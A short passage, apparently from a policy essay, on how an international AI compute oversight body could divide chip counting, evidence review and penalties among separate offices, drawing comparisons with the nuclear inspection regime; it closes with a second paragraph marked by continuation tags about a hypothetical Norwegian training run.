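Dividing the work would reduce this danger. One office could count the chips, another could judge the evidence, and member governments could decide on penalties. The nuclear system works this way, and it was slow to act over Iran partly because inspectors could not impose sanctions themselves. Governments could also give the body a narrow task, have it publish the reasons for its decisions, and let its powers lapse unless members renew them every few years.

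A body that could only withdraw a country's certificate would do less harm if misused than one that could shut down a data centre. But it could not directly stop the Norwegian company from renting those 5,000 chips, and the 90-day training run would probably end before its assessors finished reviewing Norway's regulator.
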